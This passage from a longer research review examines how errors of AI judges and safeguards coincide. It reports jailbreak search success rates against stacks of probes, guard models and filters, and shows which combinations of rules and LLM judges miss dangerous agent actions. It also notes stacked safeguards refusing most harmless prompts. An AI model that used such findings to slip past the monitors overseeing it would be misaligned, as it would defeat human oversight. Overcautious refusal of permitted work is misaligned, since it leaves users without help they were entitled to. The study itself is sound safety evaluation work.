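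The size of the effect is uncertain. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the aid also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy patients, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone, though neither difference was statistically significant. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it. The readers with the aid had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed a much smaller share of cancers, and nobody had told them it would do worse this time.

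In that earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the aid, and the aid made no significant difference on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data and found that the aid had opposite effects on different readers and cases. With the aid, the 44 less accurate readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most accurate readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

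This result needs to be confirmed in a new trial, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between the groups after examining the data. They also identified the best readers by their results without the aid, so some of those readers may have been lucky and would have done worse the next time with or without it. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence. They also found that the aid correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. The readers and the aid would therefore have tended to miss the same cancers even if the readers had ignored its marks.

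## How strongly the errors of AI models are correlated

Many safeguards are language models that judge the output of other language models. A judge is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing the errors of hundreds of models, mostly on exam questions, where wrong answers are easy to count.

### Four measures

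Two models can look alike by one measure of shared error and different by another:

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, φ | Correlation between two failure records | Whether both models gave the same wrong answer |
| Double-fault rate | Share of inputs on which both models fail | Whether that share is higher than chance would produce |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Share of shared failures in which the two answers match | How often both models are wrong |
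| Effective number of independent models | k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄), for k models with an average φ of φ̄ between pairs | How often all k models fail together |

If a judge checks a system's answers against its own, it rejects a wrong answer unless it has made the same mistake, so it matters how often the two agree when both are wrong. For example, if the judge gets half of the system's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the system on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the system's mistakes. This measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match.

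The effective number comes from survey statistics. Averaging k records with equal variance divides the variance by k if the records are independent, but only by the effective number if they are correlated. That number cannot exceed 1/φ̄ however many models are added, so when φ̄ is 0.2, any group is equivalent to at most five independent models.

Two groups of models can have the same effective number of independent models but very different chances of all failing together. Suppose that ten models each fail on 5% of inputs and that the correlation (φ) between the failures of every pair is 0.2, which gives an effective number of about 3.6. If the correlation comes from a few inputs on which every model fails, all ten fail together on about 1% of inputs. If it comes from a fifth of inputs on which each model independently has a 24% chance of failing, all ten fail together on about one in eight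 million inputs.

Leading models appear to fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them would suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 such models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another, about 3% in each. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer of these shared failures, even when the group had only one model from each provider's family.

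### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing wrong options at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

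A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, their regression predicts that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy than if both are average. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds 5.0 points, a shared company adds 6.6 and a shared architecture adds 7.6.

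Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. Where human ratings were available, the models' deviations from them were strongly correlated. Any quirks in the human ratings would add to this correlation, because every model is compared with the same ratings.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate both answer correctly 81% of the time, so simple agreement makes accurate models look alike. The researchers therefore compared agreement with what chance would produce:

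similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA measures the similarity of two models by comparing their observed agreement with their expected agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Unlike φ, CAPA accounts for how confident each model is. But it combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, and only the wrong answers can cause a joint failure.

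Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade 39 other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. They separately measured how similar the models were, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine graders gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being graded, the correlation between similarity and grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

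For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions. Excluding relatives from the judging would not remove the bias, because the bias also favoured similar models from other families. Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability.

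Kim and colleagues showed one way this bias can arise. They used a strong model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This method overrated less accurate models because it marked mistakes they shared with the strong model as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions that the strong model had got wrong.

### How much a vote can help

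Developers sometimes ask several models to judge the same output and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

The correlation (φ) between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges' vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentence pairs, the vote scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared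 with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Estimates of quantities give a similar result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models came within a factor of about three of the right answer on only 12% to 34% of questions.

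Thirty answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers to each question had scattered around the truth.

The cause was an error shared by all of a model's answers to the same question. The answers varied independently around that model's own average, but the average was usually far from the truth. The correlation appeared only across questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs. Letting the models discuss their answers made the shared error harder to notice, because three rounds of debate reduced disagreement by 93% but left that error essentially unchanged.

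Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams each made of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made only of copies of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors had almost no predictive value. They tested only small and medium-sized models, with extended reasoning turned off.

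Voting with weaker models can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

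At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer cannot tell which one from a vote. The developer could send every question on which the models disagreed to a human expert. On this test, the expert would have to review about two thirds of the questions, and would still not see any of the five questions that every model got wrong if the models all gave the same wrong answer to it.

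Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error remains when the number of voters is unlimited. In their theory, each model has a score for each yes-or-no question and fails if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all models and the rest is random. With enough models, the random parts cancel out but the common part remains, so the error rate of even the best possible voting rule approaches

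Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Here ε is the error rate of a single model, ρ is the correlation between two models' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs on 25% of questions and ρ is 0.4, combining more models cannot bring the error rate below about 14%. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, adding a less accurate model may help more than adding a more accurate one.

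### Why the errors coincide

Four common explanations for correlated errors are that the models descend from the same earlier model, that they learned from the same text, that some questions are hard for any model, and that the answer key is wrong. The first three produce real joint failures, while a wrong answer key only makes the models appear to fail together. A developer can do more about shared ancestry and training data than about hard questions.

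Errors in a test's answer key can make accurate models' errors look correlated when they are not. Suppose that 2% of the questions in a four-option test have the wrong key and that two models err independently. If each model really errs on 40% of questions, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions that both appear to get wrong, which is close to chance. If each really errs on only 5%, that figure rises to 87%, because most of their apparent errors are correct answers to questions with wrong keys. The apparent correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.02 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

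This effect could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity on tests that the best models have nearly mastered. It probably explains less of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because the models they tested made many real errors. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, correctly answered only 51% of the multiple-choice questions in the judging experiment.

Audits of answer keys have found different rates of error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of exam questions that almost every model had missed. The check found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions in one statistics exam and none in two others. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, reviewers checked 532 frequent answers that had been marked wrong and decided that only three deserved credit. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their Fermi problems as possible key errors, but removing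 those problems changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) warns that newer benchmarks inherit errors from older ones, so finding the same correlation on two benchmarks may not be independent confirmation.

To test whether hard questions explained the judges' shared errors, Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much human annotators disagreed and calculated how well a vote would do if judges erred independently within each group. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote of independent judges when there were three groups, and 13.5% when there were ten. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

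That result does not rule out hard items as the cause, because items that are easy for people may be hard for language models. The judges may also have understood the task differently from the annotators. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although this was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

Goel and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by how many models answered it correctly, rather than by how hard humans find it. They found that models were only slightly more similar on the hardest questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain why accurate models are more alike.

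Manrique and colleagues found that, of the ten hardest Colombian-law questions, two required a document that the models did not have, one concerned a court ruling made after the models were trained, and another contained an error. A different model with the same information would probably also fail the questions that depended on the missing document or the recent ruling.

Errors are more correlated between models from the same family, but most studies find that the difference is small. In Kohli's experiment, the average error correlation (φ) was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect. Manrique and colleagues report that models clustered by ability rather than by company, but they also counted agreement on right answers, so accurate models would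 have clustered together even if their errors were unrelated.

None of these studies tested whether training models on different text makes their errors less correlated. Eisenstein and colleagues had run a partial version of this test on reward models by varying the random seed. Among these studies, the closest test is by Goel and colleagues, who compared a few small models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The similarity between Falcon3-7B and two models from other companies was between 0.02 and 0.04 before tuning and about 0.16 after. Companies may tune on similar data, which could explain the increase, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from other features of tuning.

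Goel and colleagues also compared two Falcon models with different architectures. Before tuning, the two models had a similarity of 0.06, which was higher than the similarity between Falcon3-7B and the models from other companies that shared its architecture. Changing only a judge's architecture may therefore do little to make it fail on different inputs.

The format of a test can also create correlations. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall ability, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on one small model and stayed with the letters when Ali rearranged the options.

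### Finding models that fail differently

If company names are a poor guide to which judges fail on different inputs from the system, developers could instead try combining models of different strength. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading judges had an average φ of 0.44 on a standard test of preferences between two answers, which made them equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. The average φ between a leading judge and a smaller open-weight judge was only 0.07. Unequal error rates lower the maximum φ, which may explain part of this difference. Adding the more independent judges did not always produce the most accurate vote.

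Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The more patterns the texts share, the more space this saves. To exclude savings that came only from using the same characters, Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled text and counted only the savings beyond that level.

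They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. To account for wrong options that attract many models, they estimated chance agreement on each question from the errors of the other 36 models. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer errors, after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning (average rank correlation −0.216). Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different.

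The method needs no access to a model's weights or training data, and no collection of failures. But a rank correlation of −0.216 is too weak a basis for choosing a particular judge with confidence. Tieman and Markou also correct for chance using each model's overall error rate, which does not remove the effect of questions that are hard for every model. They have not yet tested whether choosing models that write differently makes a combined system more reliable.

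The correlation between two models' errors can also change with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, while the correlations among eight other models averaged 0.90. In Kohli's experiment, Claude and Gemini models were the most correlated pair, with a φ of 0.60. The studies used different measures and may have used different versions of the models, but a low correlation on one task doesn't justify assuming that errors will be independent on another.

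### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Correlations measured on familiar benchmarks may be too low for unfamiliar inputs, but in theory they could also be too high. Adding a few very hard inputs to an easy test raises φ, as in the earlier example of routine and unusual inputs. However, a test made only of unfamiliar inputs could have a low φ if they were all equally hard, even though both models failed often.

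The most direct evidence for higher correlation comes from safeguards. Yang's rule engine and language model judge had almost uncorrelated errors on the project's own collections and much more overlap on an outside one. Results from question answering are less clear:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed, to 0.78, after the removal of questions whose answers might have appeared in the training data. Surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but correlations between human forecasters are usually only 0.1 to 0.3.
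- The six leading judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had nearly the same average φ on a dataset about safety as on the standard preference test, 0.41 compared with 0.44, although they were much less accurate on the safety data.
- Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations between different models' answers of 0.59 on their main set, 0.56 on questions from a science competition and 0.37 on a set of 15 questions about objects in containers. The differences may reflect the type of question or the small third set rather than familiarity.

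The 87% agreement on wrong answers about Colombian law is higher than the 60% on HELM, but the two studies used different models and calculations. To find out whether models' errors are more correlated on unfamiliar inputs, researchers would need to test the same pairs of models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs of the same kind, with reliable answer keys for both.

Even if φ stays the same, unfamiliar inputs can cause many more joint failures. Suppose that a system and its judge each fail on 1% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, with a φ of 0.4 in both cases. They fail together on about 0.4% of familiar inputs and 4.6% of unfamiliar ones, an elevenfold increase.

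## Measurements on complete stacks of safeguards

Language models make many of the same mistakes on exam questions, but those results don't measure how many dangerous cases get past a particular set of safeguards. Two studies from 2026 measured this directly. Yang tested five safeguards on a fixed collection of agent actions and recorded what each one missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two chat models and ran automated searches for harmful requests that still got an answer.

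### A rule layer and four judges

Yang used a collection of 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. Of these, 560 are labeled dangerous and 379 safe. Yang left the other 180, which are labeled as deserving only a warning, out of the analysis. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

One safeguard is a layer of software that undoes simple ways of disguising a command, then checks the result against 170 written rules (Yang, 2026, *AgentTrust*). The other four are general-purpose language models acting as judges, three of them versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one from OpenAI.

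Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. They missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2%. The rules missed 75 actions, more than Haiku or Opus did, but Opus missed only seven of those, close to the eight or so expected if their misses were independent.

To compare stacks whose members have different miss rates, Yang calculates the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

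n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

Here, n is the number of independent safeguards, each with the group's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. Haiku and Opus have a typical miss rate of 10.5% and together miss 5.2%, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. The rules and Opus have miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5%, with a geometric mean of 11.9%, and together miss 1.25%, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. Unlike the effective number of independent models, which describes what averaging achieves, n depends on how often all the safeguards fail together.

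| Pair | Single miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

A third Claude judge caught only 3 of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus had both missed. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. When Yang paired a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with each of the other four, the pairs were worth between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

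The measure can mislead if one safeguard is much weaker than the other. Yang also tested a simple list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Pairing that list with a judge that misses 10.5% gives an n of about 1.87, even if the list catches nothing that the judge missed. That is close to the score for two independent layers, although in this case the list adds no protection beyond the judge. Complete overlap gives n = 1 only when the two miss rates are equal, so n should be compared with the lowest value possible for each pair. For the rules and Opus, that value is 1.06.

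Individual miss rates were far less stable than the pattern of overlap. The version of Sonnet in the table missed 95 dangerous actions, while an older version missed 21. In a repeat with fixed versions of the Claude judges, pairs of judges were still worth less than 1.7 layers, and pairs combining the rules with a judge were still worth at least 1.8. In the main run, a different version of Opus from the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the substitution was visible only in a log field.

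### How independent the rules are

Yang found no significant correlation between the rules' misses and any judge's, but does not conclude that the misses are independent. Before the main collection of verdicts, Yang set a standard for independence based on the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that one safeguard misses an action when the other misses it with the odds when the other catches it. The ratio had to lie between one half and two. None of the four pairs met this standard, mostly because joint misses were too rare to estimate the ratio precisely. For the rules and the OpenAI judge, the data were consistent with any ratio from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3, but Yang discarded that test because two judges whose misses were clearly linked also passed it.

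Pooling the collections also makes the rules look more independent of the judges than they are within any one collection. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the three collections and 53% in the third, which is about cloud services and access rights. That third collection was fairly easy for some judges. The DeepSeek judge, for example, missed 5.7% of its dangerous actions, compared with 10.5% in the largest collection. Pooling therefore pairs high miss rates for the rules with low ones for a judge, which lowers the overall correlation. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, the odds ratios for the four pairs rose from a range of 0.7–2.2 to 1.7–4.0. None of these higher ratios was statistically significant, but all four suggest some overlap in misses.

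The developers had used the largest collection to patch the rules, which might have inflated the rules' results on it. The effect seems to have been small, since rerunning the rules from before the patches changed the verdict on only one of the collection's dangerous actions.

Results on the cloud collection show that independence between safeguards helps little when one of them is weak. A safeguard that misses half of everything, independently of its partner, lets through half of what its partner misses. A stack of rules and one judge beat a stack of two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the largest collection, but in at most one of the 12 on the cloud collection.

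Even the cloud collection may have been too easy. An independent annotator relabelled its cases, and Yang kept only those where the new label matched the original, which removed the ambiguous ones. The short description attached to each action could also reveal the answer. The DeepSeek judge missed five of the dangerous actions when the descriptions were hidden and none when they were shown. The main results therefore come from judges that didn't see the descriptions.

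Yang's outside collection consists of risky scripts from RedCode, a public benchmark. On these scripts, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about midway between independence and complete overlap. On the 558 scripts that all the judges assessed, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. This collection is a better guide to unfamiliar cases than the pooled result, but it is only one benchmark and has no harmless scripts for measuring false alarms.

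### What an extra safeguard adds

A safeguard's own miss rate covers all dangerous actions. Its value to an existing stack depends only on the actions that the stack still lets through. To measure this, Yang started with each of the four possible panels of three judges and counted how many of the panel's joint misses each addition would catch:

| Addition to a panel of three judges | Extra catches, summed over the four panels |
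|---|---|
| The rules | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 22 |
| The weak list of 50 patterns | 9 |
| Extra cloud rules, for a stack that has the rules | 0 |

The same action can be counted once for each panel, so the totals are useful for comparing additions but don't give the number of distinct actions. The rules contributed about four times as much as a fourth judge, although they were less accurate than most of the judges. The weak list shows that an addition isn't useful just because it differs from the judges.

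The extra cloud rules cut the rules' own miss rate by about a fifth. But the judges were already catching every one of the newly caught actions, so the complete stack let through as much as before. Yang warns against generalising from one set of extra rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, but the result does show that making one safeguard more accurate does not always improve the stack.

### Actions sent to a person

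The safeguards in this study could return four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or *review*, which sends the action to a person. The stack had no person in it, so a review could count as either a catch or a miss, and Yang analysed everything both ways. A review counts as a catch in the layer counts for pairs and most of the miss rates given so far, and as a miss in the RedCode results and the table of extra catches.

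Whether a review counts as a catch or a miss matters most for the OpenAI judge, which let 8 of the 560 dangerous actions run and sent 47 to review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Counting them as misses also raises its joint misses with Haiku from 6 to 31, or from 1.1% of dangerous actions to 5.5%.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when the scoring changed, although some changed only in degree. The OpenAI judge went from most accurate to ordinary. Its misses had seemed only weakly correlated with the Claude judges' misses, but became about as correlated with them as the Claude judges' misses were with each other. It had appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges missed, but 8 of these were reviews. An earlier set of verdicts shows a clearer reversal. The rules added 68 catches and a fourth judge added 21 when reviews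 counted as misses, but the rules added only 20 and the fourth judge 22 when reviews counted as catches.

Which scoring is right depends on how reliably the human reviewer stops dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command presented as a routine request, they caught it only 13.6% of the time. If reviewers stopped that share of the 47 actions, the OpenAI judge's miss rate would be 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure than to the generous one. A trained reviewer with fewer interruptions might do much better, and Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic system.

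A reviewer's catch rate may also depend on how many cases the stack sends. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of cases. Each case beyond that lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, a guard that sent 64% of 125 actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumed fatigue. It shows why using one fixed catch rate for reviews could mislead, because adding a cautious safeguard might make the reviewer worse at handling what the other safeguards send.

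### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a different kind of stack, which includes two activation probes, a guard model, a filter for improbable text and a statistic for detecting unusual fragments of text. A sixth safeguard adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a seventh generates answers to several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. The two models behind the safeguards, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, are small and date from 2023. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a wording that would get a harmful answer. Without safeguards, it succeeded for 74% of requests against Vicuna and 15% against Llama 2.

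People who say that two safeguards "fail together" may mean any of three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured them separately:

- **The same requests are reachable past each safeguard.** The search runs against each safeguard on its own, and the evaluator compares the lists of requests for which it succeeded.
- **Both safeguards fail on the same input.** Each safeguard receives exactly the same prompts. This is the quantity in the formula with φ.
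- **Something gets past the assembled stack.** The search runs against all the safeguards at once.

The measured bypass rate can be high for each safeguard separately but low for both together. For example, one wording may get a request past the filter and a quite different wording may get it past the probe, even though no single prompt has passed both. Even if no prompt in the test set passes both, a search for prompts that do might still find one.

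### Comparing with no safeguard at all

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. Taken alone, these values suggest that the safeguards share serious blind spots.

To see what the correlations would be without shared blind spots, the researchers ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the lists of successes in the same way. The three correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. No safeguard was present, so this agreement must have come from the requests, the model, the search and the grading; for example, some requests are easier to get answered than others.

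Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.620, and the largest excess was 0.026. The three baseline runs differed from one another by more than three times that amount. When a human annotator's labels replaced the automatic grader's on the responses the annotator had checked, no pair exceeded the baseline. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what the model and the requests produce. It does not show that the safeguards fail independently, since a correlation of 0.6 makes joint failures very common.

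A baseline from two runs would have been unreliable. Against Llama 2, the first two runs gave a correlation of 0.504, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. Adding the third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded, but the three estimates varied too much to allow any comparison. The search succeeded so rarely against Llama 2 that a few requests could change the correlation substantially.

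### The same prompts for every safeguard

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts that their searches had produced against Vicuna. The correlation between the filter for improbable text and one of the probes was exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever the model answered, not because they shared a flaw. Two more safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800. These four of the seven safeguards had high correlations with each other because they almost always passed on the same model's answers.

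An evaluator can detect this by running the unprotected model on the same prompts. If a safeguard's record of failures is almost identical to the unprotected model's, the safeguard isn't preventing harm, even if it blocks a lot. One probe used with Llama 2 blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), yet its record had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's. It was blocking prompts that Llama 2 would have refused anyway. Its block rate had almost nothing to do with coverage, which counts only the model's own failures.

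### Attacking the assembled stack

The third quantity is the one users care about. The table compares three ways of estimating it. The middle column counts requests for which every one of the separate searches succeeded:

| Safeguards | Success past the strongest one alone | Success in every separate search | Success past the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 3% | 2% | 2% |
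| Six, without the guard model, Vicuna | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes, Vicuna | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Filter and text statistic, Vicuna | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Six, without the guard model, Llama 2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

The assembled stack let through more than the separate searches predicted in every row except the first, where there was too little room for a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search probably accounts for a large part of it. Each search misses some requests by chance, and the middle column counts a request only if every search succeeds, while an attacker on the assembled stack needs only one success. If two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only about 67%. That seven-point gap occurs without any safeguards and is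 about as large as the gaps for the pairs.

The direction of the error can depend on the search. In an earlier version of the study, the search found nothing that got past the assembled six-member stack, although the separate results had predicted 19%.

Multiplying the six single success rates on Vicuna would give an even more optimistic forecast of 14%. Most of that error comes from counting Vicuna's own resistance six times, rather than from correlation between the safeguards. Each single rate already includes the chance that Vicuna itself refuses. Counting that resistance once, and then applying the reduction that each safeguard achieved on its own, gives about 62%. This is close to the 57% measured, so the combined effect was small mainly because the individual safeguards were weak.

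Adding a second safeguard gave no extra protection in any of the four pairs tested, and the guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection. Even the guard model's protection depended on the attack. A second automated search, with a thirtieth of the first one's budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. The second search succeeded only 22% of the time against unprotected Vicuna, so the guard model barely reduced its success rate.

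Stacking safeguards also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100, while the seven-member stack refused 83. Of those 83 refusals, 23 occurred only when safeguards were combined, because some safeguards change the prompt or the answer that others then examine.

### Shared mechanism or shared difficulty

Two safeguards may miss the same case because they work the same way, or because the case is hard for almost any safeguard. Replacing one with a different kind of safeguard helps only if they missed it because they work the same way. Both studies tried to separate these causes, but neither fully succeeded.

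Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other safeguards missed it. When Yang used only the other two judges to measure difficulty, it explained 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses between two judges, depending on how Yang counted reviews. Including the rules in the measure reduced this to 32% or 48%. Neither measure is clearly right. If all language models share a blind spot, using other language models to measure difficulty makes that blind spot look like difficulty. The rules don't have this problem, but their misses are weak evidence of what is hard for a language model.

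Yang found that disguised commands got past two judges at once less often than other dangerous actions of similar difficulty did. This does not support the obvious explanation for shared failures, that disguise fools all the judges in the same way. The test for the most heavily disguised commands was based on at most three joint misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed instead adjusted for how often the search got each request answered without any safeguard. This removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. All seven safeguards protected the same model in each experiment, so the remaining correlation could come from that model, the way the benchmark was built or the grader. To find out, researchers would have to keep the safeguards fixed and vary the model they protect.

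This experiment also couldn't test the most promising result of the other experiment, the low overlap between rules and judges. The only safeguard here that doesn't use a neural network is the text statistic, which blocked almost nothing on Vicuna.

Both studies conclude that developers have to measure the assembled stack, because results for separate safeguards do not predict what the stack will let through. They differ on how to choose which safeguards to combine. Yang recommends combining safeguards that work in different ways, provided each performs adequately on the cases at hand. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the correlations between their safeguards were too uncertain to rank the pairs.

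Both studies also found few or no joint failures where the stack was strongest. Only two of 560 actions got past all five of Yang's safeguards, and none of the search's 300 attempts got past the seven-member stack around Llama 2. Such results are encouraging for the cases tested, but they leave very little data for estimating how often the stack will fail.

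## Choosing test cases in which both parts are likely to fail

Random tests of a good stack produce few joint failures, and often none. An evaluator can find more with the same number of tests by choosing cases where the system and the safeguard are both likely to be weak. The evaluator can start from what they know about how developers built the two parts, and doesn't need an attacker.

### Listing what the parts share

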